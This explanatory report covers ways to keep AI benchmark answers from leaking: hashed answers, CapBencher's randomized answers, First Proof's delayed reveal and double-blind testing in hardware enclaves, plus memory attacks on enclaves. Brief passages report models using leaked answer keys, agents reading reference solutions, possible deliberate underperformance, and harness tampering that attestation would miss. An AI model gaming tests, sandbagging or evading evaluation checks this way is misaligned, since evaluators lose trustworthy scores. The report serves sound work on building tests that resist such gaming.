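In NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a voluntary program whose testing was due to start in summer 2026, developers submit their models and NIST runs them on hidden data in its own closed environment. NIST's *FAQs* list three initial subjects: quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. Testing at NIST hides both the questions and the answers from the developer, but the developer has to hand over the model. NIST promises to protect both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive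 material that is not secret, so both sides have to trust NIST.

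## Publishing answers in a form that cannot be read back

With a separate grader, outsiders have to send their outputs, or the whole model, to whoever holds the answers. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* argues that this requires trusting a single organization, and that participants can still fit their models to the test by submitting repeatedly. Publishing the answers in plaintext avoids this need for trust but risks contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination had worsened sharply within a month and had reached base models, which have been trained on general text but not yet trained to be assistants.

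Some researchers have looked for ways to make answers public but hard to use. Bricman proposes hashing them. CapBencher, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, publishes one of several correct answers to each question. The mathematicians behind a test called First Proof encrypted their answers and released them about a week later.

### Building a hashmark

Bricman starts from tests on dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where an ordinary benchmark would double as a reference work for anyone who wanted to cause harm. The aim is to let outsiders check what a model already knows without teaching them anything new. Bricman's solution is the hashmark, a benchmark whose authors hash the answers before publishing it. With a harmless question, the process looks like this:

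1. Several experts write questions and answers. One of them asks which metal has the highest melting point and writes down "tungsten".
2. Each expert hashes the answers with a deliberately slow hash function, using the question as the salt, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
3. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, hash these answers in the same way and send them back.
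4. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, along with those on which the experts' hashes differ.
5. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plaintext with their hashed answers.
6. Anyone can now put the questions to a model, hash its answers and count the matches.

The fourth step works because the same answer to the same question always produces the same hash. If five experts all wrote "tungsten", the auditor sees five identical hashes and can tell that the experts agree without learning their answer. Nobody has to hold a complete answer key in plaintext, whereas the operator of a separate grader can read the whole key. The agent, the model's developer and the owner of the machine all see the same questions and hashes.

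Because the auditor sees only hashes, they cannot check whether the answers make sense. If all the experts make the same mistake, it goes into the test. If one expert writes "tungsten" and another writes "wolfram", an older name for the same metal, the hashes differ and the auditor may throw out a good question.

Bricman's paper is a proposal and contains no experiments, so the case for hashmarks rests on what people know about hashing passwords.

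### What a guess costs

Websites moved from encrypting passwords to hashing them because a hash has no key for an intruder to find. An intruder can still hash guesses until one matches the stored hash, trying either every possible sequence of characters or a list of likely passwords.

Slow hash functions such as bcrypt, scrypt and argon2 make each of these attempts take a set amount of computing time or memory. A website can only slow them down so far before its users lose patience with the login page. Bricman argues that the experts and evaluators who use a hashmark could tolerate a much longer wait, and suggests settings for a version of argon2 under which one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash per minute. Each hash also takes 100 MiB of memory, which makes it harder to speed up the search with graphics processors or custom chips.

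At that rate, the costs are as follows:

| Task | Hashes | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a yes-or-no question | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Score a model's answers to 1,000 questions | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| Try 10,000 candidates on one question | 10,000 | 7 days |
| Try 10,000 candidates on each of 1,000 questions | 10,000,000 | 19 years |

Searching the whole list takes 7 core-days, or half that on average if the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The last row shows why the salt matters. Without it, a guesser could attack all 1,000 questions in the same 7 core-days.

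Many cores can share this work, so 1,000 cores would cut the 19 years to a week. Bricman therefore suggests making the function slower for more sensitive subjects and as computing gets cheaper.

A slow hash function also makes scoring slower for honest users. Seventeen core-hours are about one hour on a 16-core desktop computer, which is tolerable for a single score. But an evaluator who compares ten models and runs each of them five times needs 50,000 hashes, or about 35 core-days. Slowing the function further increases the computing time for the guesser and the evaluator by the same factor, and it doesn't usefully protect questions with few possible answers. At one hash per hour, a guesser could still find the answer to a yes-or-no question within two hours, while scoring 1,000 answers would take six core-weeks.

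### When a model does the guessing

A factual question gives clues to its answer, whereas a well-chosen password is random and gives a guesser little reason to try one candidate before another. Bricman concedes that a capable model can exploit these clues by trying the most likely answers first, which the paper calls likelihood prioritization. Checking a model's first hundred guesses takes less than two core-hours, compared with seven core-days for the list of 10,000.

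Slow hashing and salting are the only parts of the protocol that help against this, and Bricman gives two reasons they may be enough. First, a hashmark only has to make the search harder and less attractive than other ways of getting the same knowledge. Second, a model that finds the answer in a few attempts arguably had some of the knowledge already. Bricman qualifies the second argument because a program that tries every possible sequence of characters also finds the answer eventually, and it would be misleading to say that the program knew it. Bricman suggests treating knowledge as a matter of degree, measured by how far a system narrows the search for each unit of computation.

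Both arguments suit Bricman's purpose better than an evaluator's. If the goal is to keep dangerous facts from people who lack them, it matters less that a model can confirm an answer it nearly knew. But an evaluator needs a valid score, and a model that can check its guesses before submitting them will score higher than its knowledge justifies.

Besides guessing single answers, someone could train a model against the hashes, rewarding it for each match, and end up with a tool more useful than the answers themselves. Bricman expects this to be difficult. A hash shows only whether an answer is completely right, so the model gets no reward for coming close, and every check takes another minute of computing.

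The protocol also relies on the honesty of whoever runs the test. A developer can claim any score, high or low, and a model can give wrong answers on purpose. Bricman therefore thinks hashmarks are useful only to people who want to know what their own models can do, and hopes that zero-knowledge proofs will one day let others check the results.

### Answers a hash cannot grade

Hashes allow only exact matching, so a correct answer that is worded differently from the stored one will be rejected. The grader can convert an output to lowercase and remove punctuation before hashing it, but "wolfram" still won't match the hash of "tungsten", even though both are correct.

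Even a correct answer can be hard to find in the output. If a model responds with "The metal with the highest melting point is tungsten", a grader with the plaintext answer can search the sentence for it. A grader with only the hash needs the exact word to hash, so the instructions must require a fixed answer format.

Bricman's remedy is to choose questions with a narrow, well-defined answer, such as a chemical's standard name or its SMILES code, which represents the molecule's structure as a line of text. Such questions still need careful wording. Ethanol, for example, can be written in SMILES as "CCO" or "OCC", and the two have unrelated hashes, so the question writer would have to specify which form to use.

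This format does not work for free-text explanations or numeric answers with a tolerance. It also does not work for programming tasks, because nobody can run a hidden test from its hash.

The remaining questions need answers that are both unambiguous and hard to guess, requirements that tend to conflict. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade automatically, but a guesser can find the answer to a four-option question by computing at most four hashes. A long, detailed answer is hard to guess, but two experts are unlikely to write it in exactly the same way. Obscure names and codes meet both requirements, so a hashmark is better at testing recall of specialized facts than reasoning or practical skill.

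### Questions that give too much away

Hashing leaves the questions in plaintext. When Bricman posted the proposal online, a reader who was building tests on sensitive subjects replied that this was probably its biggest problem, because the questions alone contain too much dangerous information. An expert's question can show which methods or materials are worth a closer look.

Bricman discusses a similar risk, called attention hazards, and cites an article about files from an al-Qaeda computer. The files suggest that the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make. Conspicuously hiding the answers could likewise signal that they are worth finding.

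Mixing the sensitive questions with many harmless ones can reduce the risk, because an attacker does not know where to spend effort, but it makes the score harder to interpret. If 100 of 1,000 questions are sensitive, a model that gets 900 right might have missed all 100 of them, and a model that gets only 100 right might have answered exactly those. Bricman considers both cases extremely unlikely but cannot rule them out. The test builder had also considered adding decoys but was less hopeful, since some questions would be unsafe among any plausible number of them.

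Hiding the questions as well is difficult because the model has to understand them. Bricman considers scrambling each question so that a model can still respond to it but a person cannot read it, and notes that a model could probably translate it back. Another idea in the paper is to release the questions in stages, with the answers to each stage as the key to the next. This would add complexity and draw even more attention to the questions in the first stage.

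The test builder preferred to use an organization that both sides trust. It would receive the questions from the evaluator and the model from the developer, run the test on a secure computing cluster, and then prove that it had deleted everything. Another participant pointed out that moving a very large model out of its developer's systems would be difficult. The proposal also requires a trusted organization, which hashmarks were supposed to make unnecessary.

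This objection has little force for a test of general knowledge or mathematics, because the questions are harmless. A developer who has the questions can still work out the answers and train a model on them.

### A ceiling that works as an alarm

*CapBencher* instead assumes that published answers may leak and makes a leak visible in the score. Benchmark creators prepare several logically correct answers to each question and publish only one, chosen at random.

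Suppose a test includes the question "Take the atomic number of tungsten and add either 1 or 2, choosing at random." Tungsten's atomic number is 74, so 75 and 76 are both correct. The question writer tosses a coin and publishes 76. A reader who sees 76 cannot tell whether the atomic number is 74 or 75. A model that gets the atomic number right will match the published answer about half the time, because it also has to choose at random between 75 and 76.

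The best accuracy that an honest model can expect is called the Bayes accuracy. If every question has m equally likely correct answers, it is 1/m. For a test with n questions, of which a model can truly answer a share a, the expected score is

expected matches = n × a / m

if we ignore lucky matches on questions the model cannot answer. With 1,000 questions and two correct answers to each, a perfect model expects 500 matches. A model that would have got 640 right on the original test expects 320. Since everyone's expected score falls by the same factor, the order of the models stays the same.

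A score well above 500 is therefore suspicious. The score of a perfect model that has not seen the published answers has a standard deviation of about 16, so it would reach 520 about once in nine attempts, but 550 less than once in a thousand. A model that has memorized the published answers can match all 1,000, which ability alone could not explain. With only 100 questions, a perfect model that has not seen the answers would reach 55 matches about 18% of the time, so a score of 55% on a test that small would be weak evidence of memorization.

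In *CapBencher*'s experiments, which cover a range of benchmarks, models and training methods, the alarm accurately detected overfitting to the test. The 2025 workshop version covered only contamination, but the ICML paper also covers gaming, such as a developer using leaderboard feedback to tune a model to the test. The check needs only the model's answers, so it also works for models available only through an API, and it adds much less computation than slow hashing.

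Although a score above the ceiling is strong evidence of a leak, a model that has memorized leaked answers can still score below it. Suppose the model with an honest expectation of 320 has memorized 200 of the published answers. It gets those 200 right and matches 32% of the other 800, for a total of 456. The leak has raised its score by 136, but the score is still below the ceiling of 500. This model would have to memorize about 265 answers before its expected score reached the ceiling. A stronger model that could answer 900 of the original questions would need to memorize only about 91. The method is therefore most sensitive for models at the top of a leaderboard.

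The lower ceiling also makes the test less precise. A gap of 40 questions between two models shrinks to 20, while random variation in their scores stays about the same. An evaluator would need between three and four times as many questions to tell them apart with the same confidence.

CapBencher does not stop an agent that finds the answer file during a test from using it, because the published answers are in plaintext. The method would detect an agent that copied all of them, but not one that copied a handful, and in the BrowseComp runs Claude Opus 4.6 used the decrypted answer key on only 2 of 1,266 problems. The method is also unsuitable for Bricman's dangerous subjects, since a reader who can narrow an answer down to two possibilities has learned most of it.

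Another way to detect that a model has trained on a benchmark is to watermark the questions, though this does not hide the answers. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) has a language model reword the questions so that they carry a hidden statistical pattern, which another model picks up if it trains on them. In trials with small models, this revealed contamination that had raised accuracy on one benchmark by only 5%, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm.

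### Encrypting now and revealing later

Hashes and randomized short answers do not work for mathematical proofs, which may run to several pages and can take many valid forms. First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics, relied on timing to protect its proofs. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research. They had solved all ten but had not published the solutions. Scientific American describes the questions as lemmas, small theorems proved on the way to a larger result.

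The questions came out on February 5, 2026, according to UNU's *Mathematicians Create New AI Math Test With Unpublished Problems*. The mathematicians also encrypted their proofs themselves and uploaded them, but withheld the key until just before midnight on February 13. During those eight days, anyone could work on the problems with any AI system, and a search agent that found the encrypted file would have found no key. This is the important difference from BrowseComp, whose key has to stay public for as long as people want to run the test.

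Uploading the proofs in advance also worked much like a commitment. Once the files were readable, people could see that the mathematicians had complete solutions from the start and had not adapted them to the AI systems' output.

After the deadline, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues presented the proofs in *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (2026), along with the best responses they had obtained from public AI systems before the release. They hoped this would help experts judge other attempts, but did not grade the submissions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems and notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The company's chief scientist thought six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct.

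Encryption kept the official proofs secret for eight days, but it could not stop a person from solving a problem and passing the solution to a model. OpenAI's attempts involved feedback from human mathematicians, and Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that no one could independently check whether the AI systems in the February round had received human help.

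### Why such a test serves only once

Now that the February proofs are public, developers can train on them and agents can find them, so a high score on those ten problems no longer shows that a model solved them itself. Encrypting the proofs again would not help, because people already have copies. A test that reveals its answers on a fixed date therefore needs new questions for every round, while a hashmark can in principle stay in use for years if nobody guesses its answers.

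First Proof has done this twice since. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a June round with ten new problems and much stricter rules. The organizers ran all the tests themselves, on rented cloud machines that received the problems but not the human proofs. Each system had 24 hours and no human input. The machines could reach the internet, but the proofs had never appeared there, so the organizers could protect them by leaving them unpublished. About 30 experts graded the results without knowing which system had produced them. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

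Finding questions that are still secret takes considerable effort. The organizers asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through services that promised to keep no data. They used such services to try the candidate problems on several leading models. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper by searching from which the answer followed quickly. They did not try the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which they later tested, because OpenAI did not offer it on those terms. Keeping the problems secret before the test therefore depended partly on contracts.

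An unpublished proof can still closely resemble published ones. Three systems solved the second problem of the June round by adapting a proof that its author had published for a similar problem. Several of the solutions followed the earlier paper almost line by line, including its terminology and labels, without citing it. The answer itself had never been public, so this was not contamination in the usual sense, but it shows that a model may not have to find the central idea on its own even if the answer is kept secret.

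First Proof (2026) held a third round in October, in which the best of five systems solved nine of ten problems, and plans another for January 2027. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) publishes the human proofs, the AI systems' solutions, the referees' reports and the logs. This lets outsiders check the grading, but it also means the questions can no longer serve as a held-out test. Castelvecchi expects companies that did not take part in the June round to try its problems informally on their own systems. The companies can learn something from these trials, but outsiders cannot know whether a model had already seen the solutions.

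New questions also make it harder to measure progress. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil, the best system in October, solved two more problems than in June. But the October problems were different, and their known proofs could be up to twelve pages long instead of eight. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi it was unclear whether the unsolved June problems were harder than the others. With ten problems in a round, a difference of two could come from the choice of questions as easily as from a better system.

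## Running the evaluation inside a hardware enclave

First Proof needs new problems for every round because it publishes the old ones. An evaluator who wants to reuse a test has to keep both the questions and the answers from the model's developer. The developer usually wants to keep the model's weights from the evaluator. A separate grading machine doesn't resolve this, because running the model still requires sending the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator. An enclave can run the model on the questions without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator.

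Before sending anything in, each side has to find out whether the enclave is genuine and what software it is running.

### Checking an enclave from outside

Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that the chip is genuine.

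A separate, temporary key encrypts the enclave's memory. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys kept only in the protected memory.

The enclave's protections do not make the software inside it trustworthy. If the enclave runs a remote-login service, for example, an administrator could log in and change the program after the evaluator has checked it. A program could also copy the test out of the enclave. The operating system therefore must not support remote login, a keyboard or a screen, and the applications must not be able to send out anything the parties have not agreed to.

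To show which software it has loaded, the machine measures, or hashes, each layer. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the evaluation program, and the chip signs the hashes in a report.

The hashes are of little use unless the evaluator knows what they should be. Reproducible builds solve this by ensuring that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can compile the code or rely on somebody else who has. If the operator has substituted a different program, a single honest person can expose it by publishing the mismatch. But *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether people can rebuild enclave software, notes that auditing and compiling the code takes time and expertise that most users lack. The chip's lowest-level software is closed source, so the evaluator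 has to trust the manufacturer for that.

The evaluator also sends the enclave a random number, which the report must include to show that it isn't a copy of an old report. The report contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started, and the evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection. The evaluator sends the test only after checking the signature, the random number and every hash.

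A gap in this process can undermine the rest. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the company's audit of the enclaves in which WhatsApp runs AI features on private messages. The system loaded some configuration data after the measurement, so an insider could have changed that data without affecting the attestation. The attestation reports also lacked a fresh random value, so an old report could pass as current. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fixed both problems before launch. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them severe, which Trail of Bits attributes to Meta's implementation rather than to the basic idea of enclaves.

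### The double-blind procedure

An enclave by itself protects a customer from the cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers, the model's owner and the test's owner, from each other. If both can read all the code, they can agree on a program that takes the weights and the questions and outputs a score. They check that the enclave is running this program before they send in their data.

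The developer may regard the code that runs the model as a trade secret, and the evaluator may want to hide some of the scoring method. Each side would then have to approve code that it cannot read and that might copy its data out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the secret code down into parts that are not secret. A model's code consists largely of basic operations from public libraries like PyTorch, such as adding arrays of numbers. The developer can black out the confidential passages while a program called syft-restrict confirms that they use only operations on an agreed list. If nothing on the list can send data over a network, the hidden passages cannot send the questions anywhere. The evaluator can hide parts of the scoring code in the same way.

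PySyft, a software library from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange. For the test with 1,000 questions, the procedure would be:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and code, and the evaluator gathers the questions, answers and scoring code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
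3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock version, such as a fake model or made-up questions, for the other to work with. The parties can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real code and data.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, with the confidential passages blacked out and a confirmation that they keep to the list. Both then give their approval.
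7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand. It then shuts down.

The result could be a single number, such as 640 correct answers, or include every response the model gave, depending on the code the parties approved.

### From GPT-2 to a private model

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early version that OpenMined tried in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute provided five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The evaluation ran on an NVIDIA H100, an AI processor, in Microsoft's cloud.

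Both the model and the data were public, so neither needed protection, and the aim was to learn how two organizations would agree on a computation. Writing, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of that time, was spent moving the data, running the model and returning the results. Participants also wanted a simpler way to see that the enclave was secure, comparable to the padlock in a web browser.

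The first trials with real secrets came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The company made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite available to two evaluators. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

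AVERI's test ran in Google's cloud on a single H100 and a processor with TDX, Intel's enclave technology. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

Trask and colleagues report no scores or running times. The pilots show that two organizations can set up such a test with material they really want to protect, but not how fast it runs or whether the model scores the same as it would through an ordinary API.

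### What the evaluators had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 system fell short of its design. The check on hidden code requires the model's code to use only operations from public libraries, but Gemini's code also uses Google's own software. Replacing that software would have taken too much engineering work for this project, so some of the code could be neither inspected nor checked against the list of permitted operations. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

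Attestation gives an evaluator little assurance about code they cannot inspect. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that outsiders cannot compute the expected hash of a proprietary program. They can confirm that a program with a certain hash is running, but not that it behaves as it should. Imamura proposes using one enclave workload to build the program from its source code and another to run automated checks on the same source, publishing the verdicts but not the code. An evaluator would then rely on the quality of the checks instead of the developer's word.

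The operating system raised a different problem, because nobody outside Google can reproduce its builds exactly without Google's private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. Google also hired the security company NCC Group to review the platform, Confidential Space. *Public Report* (Gazdag, 2022) states that NCC found no vulnerabilities in the components it examined, but the review was four years before the pilot.

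Google's services also signed and verified the attestation reports. Google Cloud customers can check the resulting certificates themselves, but this confirms only that Google issued them, not that Google verified the enclave correctly. Google notes that customers in heavily regulated industries may require third-party attestation.

The evaluators had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer collude. Here, Google supplied the model, the uninspected code, the cloud and the attestation service, so a dishonest Google might have been able to access the prompts without Intel's or NVIDIA's help. The setup protected much better against accidental leaks, because the prompts did not pass through Google's ordinary API.

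The method also has to work for larger models. Flash-Lite ran on one H100, but Trask and colleagues write that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and will need clusters of enclaves across many machines. They plan to work on this next. They consider computing a smaller obstacle than the legal agreements and code reviews, which matches the experience in 2024.

### What an enclave costs

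Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from a 2023 post about the H100 on NVIDIA's technical blog. They did not measure the overhead in the pilot.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of a similar system, although it ran without a GPU (the kind of processor that normally runs AI models). The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a key pair. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then upload the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test, outputs one overall result and signs a statement linking it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.

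An optional step before the test shrinks the model by storing its weights less precisely, and the enclave certifies which original the smaller version came from. After the test, the developer can run the model for users in another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the one in the log and stops if they differ. A user can then verify that a response came from a model with that test result.

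The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon both runs the cloud and supplies the security hardware, so assuming that the cloud company and the hardware supplier will not collude offers no protection. Both parties to the evaluation have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several kinds of enclave so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

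They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on three public benchmarks, with 500 prompts from each. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and the other two tested summarization and toxic responses. They compared the enclave with ordinary computing on the same number of processor cores, with the same machine using all its cores, and with a GPU:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
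|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

With four cores, the enclave was about 10% slower than ordinary computing. The price per token more than doubled, mainly because the enclave needed a machine twice as large and used only half its cores. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences in accuracy between the first three setups to randomness in the model's responses. The GPU did better partly because it had enough memory to run the model at higher precision.

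The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran without one. At the enclave's speed, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with just over eight minutes on the GPU. That speed may be acceptable for short answers, but an agent can use millions of tokens on a single task.

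Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about 5x, which is still far more than NVIDIA's figure of under 5%. Neither figure comes from a complete double-blind evaluation, and there is no published measurement of the overhead for one.

### When the model is an agent

The 2026 pilots hid prompts from a developer but did not test whether an enclave can hide an answer key from the model. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs and had its own staff judge them, so the enclave did not need to contain an answer key. The model also only responded to prompts, whereas an agent with a shell could have searched the enclave for files.

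*Attestable Audits* comes closer, because it puts the test data and the grading code in the enclave with the model. It also adds a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the software that produces the attestation. But in the published protocol, the model, the test code and the test data all share this sandbox, so it doesn't protect the answers from the model. This made no difference for a Llama model that could only produce text, but an agent that could run commands in the same sandbox might be able to read the answers.

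In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a working agent into an enclave, though for a different purpose. They wanted to prove to users that a developer really runs a certain guardrail, a program that checks an agent's responses for unsafe or false content. The enclave loads and measures a public program containing the guardrail. This program then loads the developer's agent, which stays secret and is not measured.

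Running the agent and guardrail in an Amazon enclave made them 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical machine that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave and received its prompts through OpenAI's API, so the same setup would not hide a test's questions from the model's developer.

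Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in the measured program could let the agent bypass the guardrail, for example by running its own commands inside the enclave. They suggest fixing any flaws and allowing developers to add only prompts, not executable code. The restriction to prompts would not suit a test of coding or hacking ability, where the agent has to write and run programs.

### Whether attestation would catch an agent that tampers

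Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test advanced models on capabilities such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the software that connects the model to its tools and runs the test), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. The documentation for the technology in the 2026 pilot gives little support for this idea, because it describes measuring software as it loads, not monitoring it continuously while it runs.

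Intel (2025) specifies that TDX measures the enclave's initial contents while the enclave is being built and then finalizes the measurement, after which nothing can be added to it. The initial contents are typically just the software that starts the virtual machine, and most other code loads later.

For later code, TDX has four run-time registers, which start at zero. Software inside the enclave can update a register as follows:

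new value = SHA384(old value || x)

Here, x is the new entry, usually the hash of something the enclave is about to load, || joins two values, and SHA384 is a standard hash function. Each register value depends on all the earlier ones, so software cannot remove an entry. But a register changes only when software inside the enclave adds an entry.

Suppose the enclave records the harness's hash at the start, and an hour later an agent changes the harness in memory. Unless another program notices the change and records it, the registers stay the same and a new attestation report would show the same hashes as before. Trask and colleagues describe much the same problem, in which an administrator logs in and alters the code after the evaluator has checked it.

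A hash mismatch would not automatically stop the machine. Under Intel's design, software inside the enclave has to request each report, so a person or program would need to obtain a new report during the test, compare the hashes and end the run if they differ.

Google's platform also takes its measurements before the software runs. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* confirms that Confidential Space uses Intel's run-time registers, and its *Confidential Space security overview* says the system measures the startup software, the core of the operating system, and the container with its configuration. After attestation, the platform relies on a stripped-down operating system that has no remote login and whose system files nobody can modify unnoticed. These barriers may well stop an agent from tampering with the system, but they work by limiting what it can do, much like an ordinary sandbox.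 In the pilot, the model's weights entered the enclave as separate data, so the container's hash alone would not reveal a change to them.

Google's overview of these defenses lists attackers such as a dishonest operator of the machine, someone who sends false data to the attestation service, and a data owner who submits harmful input. It doesn't list an agent under test, which would already be inside the container, running as part of the program that the platform is meant to protect. The closest case it lists is a data owner whose input exploits a flaw in that program, and Google leaves it to the program's author to prevent this.

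Attestation would detect a harness altered before the enclave loaded it, provided the evaluator knew the correct hash. This is useful against a developer or cloud company that swaps the software. But an agent can steal an answer without altering any software. In the Ansible task, the agent read the reference solution from a file in its container, so even an enclave that constantly measured all its software would have shown the correct hashes.

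## Attacks on enclaves and what they mean for an evaluator

An enclave protects a test only if the machine's owner cannot read the enclave's memory or fake its attestation. Since the end of 2024, researchers have done both on the main kinds of enclave used for AI. The cheapest physical attack needed less than $10 of equipment, and other attacks needed only control of the machine's software.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The cloud company controls the host, including the hypervisor, the program that starts and manages the virtual machines. SGX, an older Intel technology, protects single programs, and it still matters because TDX depends on an SGX enclave for attestation. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs extend the protection to a model's main calculations.

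### Devices attached to the memory

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to separate memory modules. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access could learn an enclave's secrets by watching this traffic. But the equipment cost about $170,000, so companies that relied on enclaves could dismiss such attacks as impractical outside a laboratory.

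The BadRAM attack, disclosed in December 2024, uses a tampered memory module to access encrypted memory on AMD's SEV-SNP and defeat its attestation. SecurityWeek quotes the discoverers' figure of less than $10 for the equipment. In *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, AMD rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10, and warns that an attacker with full control of the operating system may not need physical access if a memory module doesn't follow the standard. Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX already had countermeasures, according to *Rogue Memory*, the discoverers' account of the attack.

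The Belgian university KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on BadRAM, reports that software fixes for that attack followed. In 2025 the same team and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, which the fixes do not stop. This attack works against both SGX and SEV-SNP, leaves no trace, and uses a device that costs less than 50 euros. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke SGX at about the same time. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the devices used in the two attacks cost between $50 and $1,000. Both attacks applied only to DDR4, an older type of memory.

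In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, the current type of memory. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that costs under $1,000 and works on recent Intel and AMD servers. The attacker must also control the core of the operating system. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) lowered the price of the parts for an attack device to $159. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. Somebody has to visit the server once to install it, and an attacker who controls the host can then do everything else in software. On TDX, the researchers read the memory of another customer's virtual machine while it kept running with its attestation unchanged. They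 also forged the attestation of their own virtual machine. TDX has a stronger memory-protection mode that prevents the data theft but not the forgery.

| Attack | Affected technology | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | SEV-SNP | Under $10 | Access to protected memory, false attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Data from protected memory |
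| WireTap (2025) | SGX, with DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, secrets from AMD virtual machines |
| DDRop (2026) | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, data from protected memory and false attestation |

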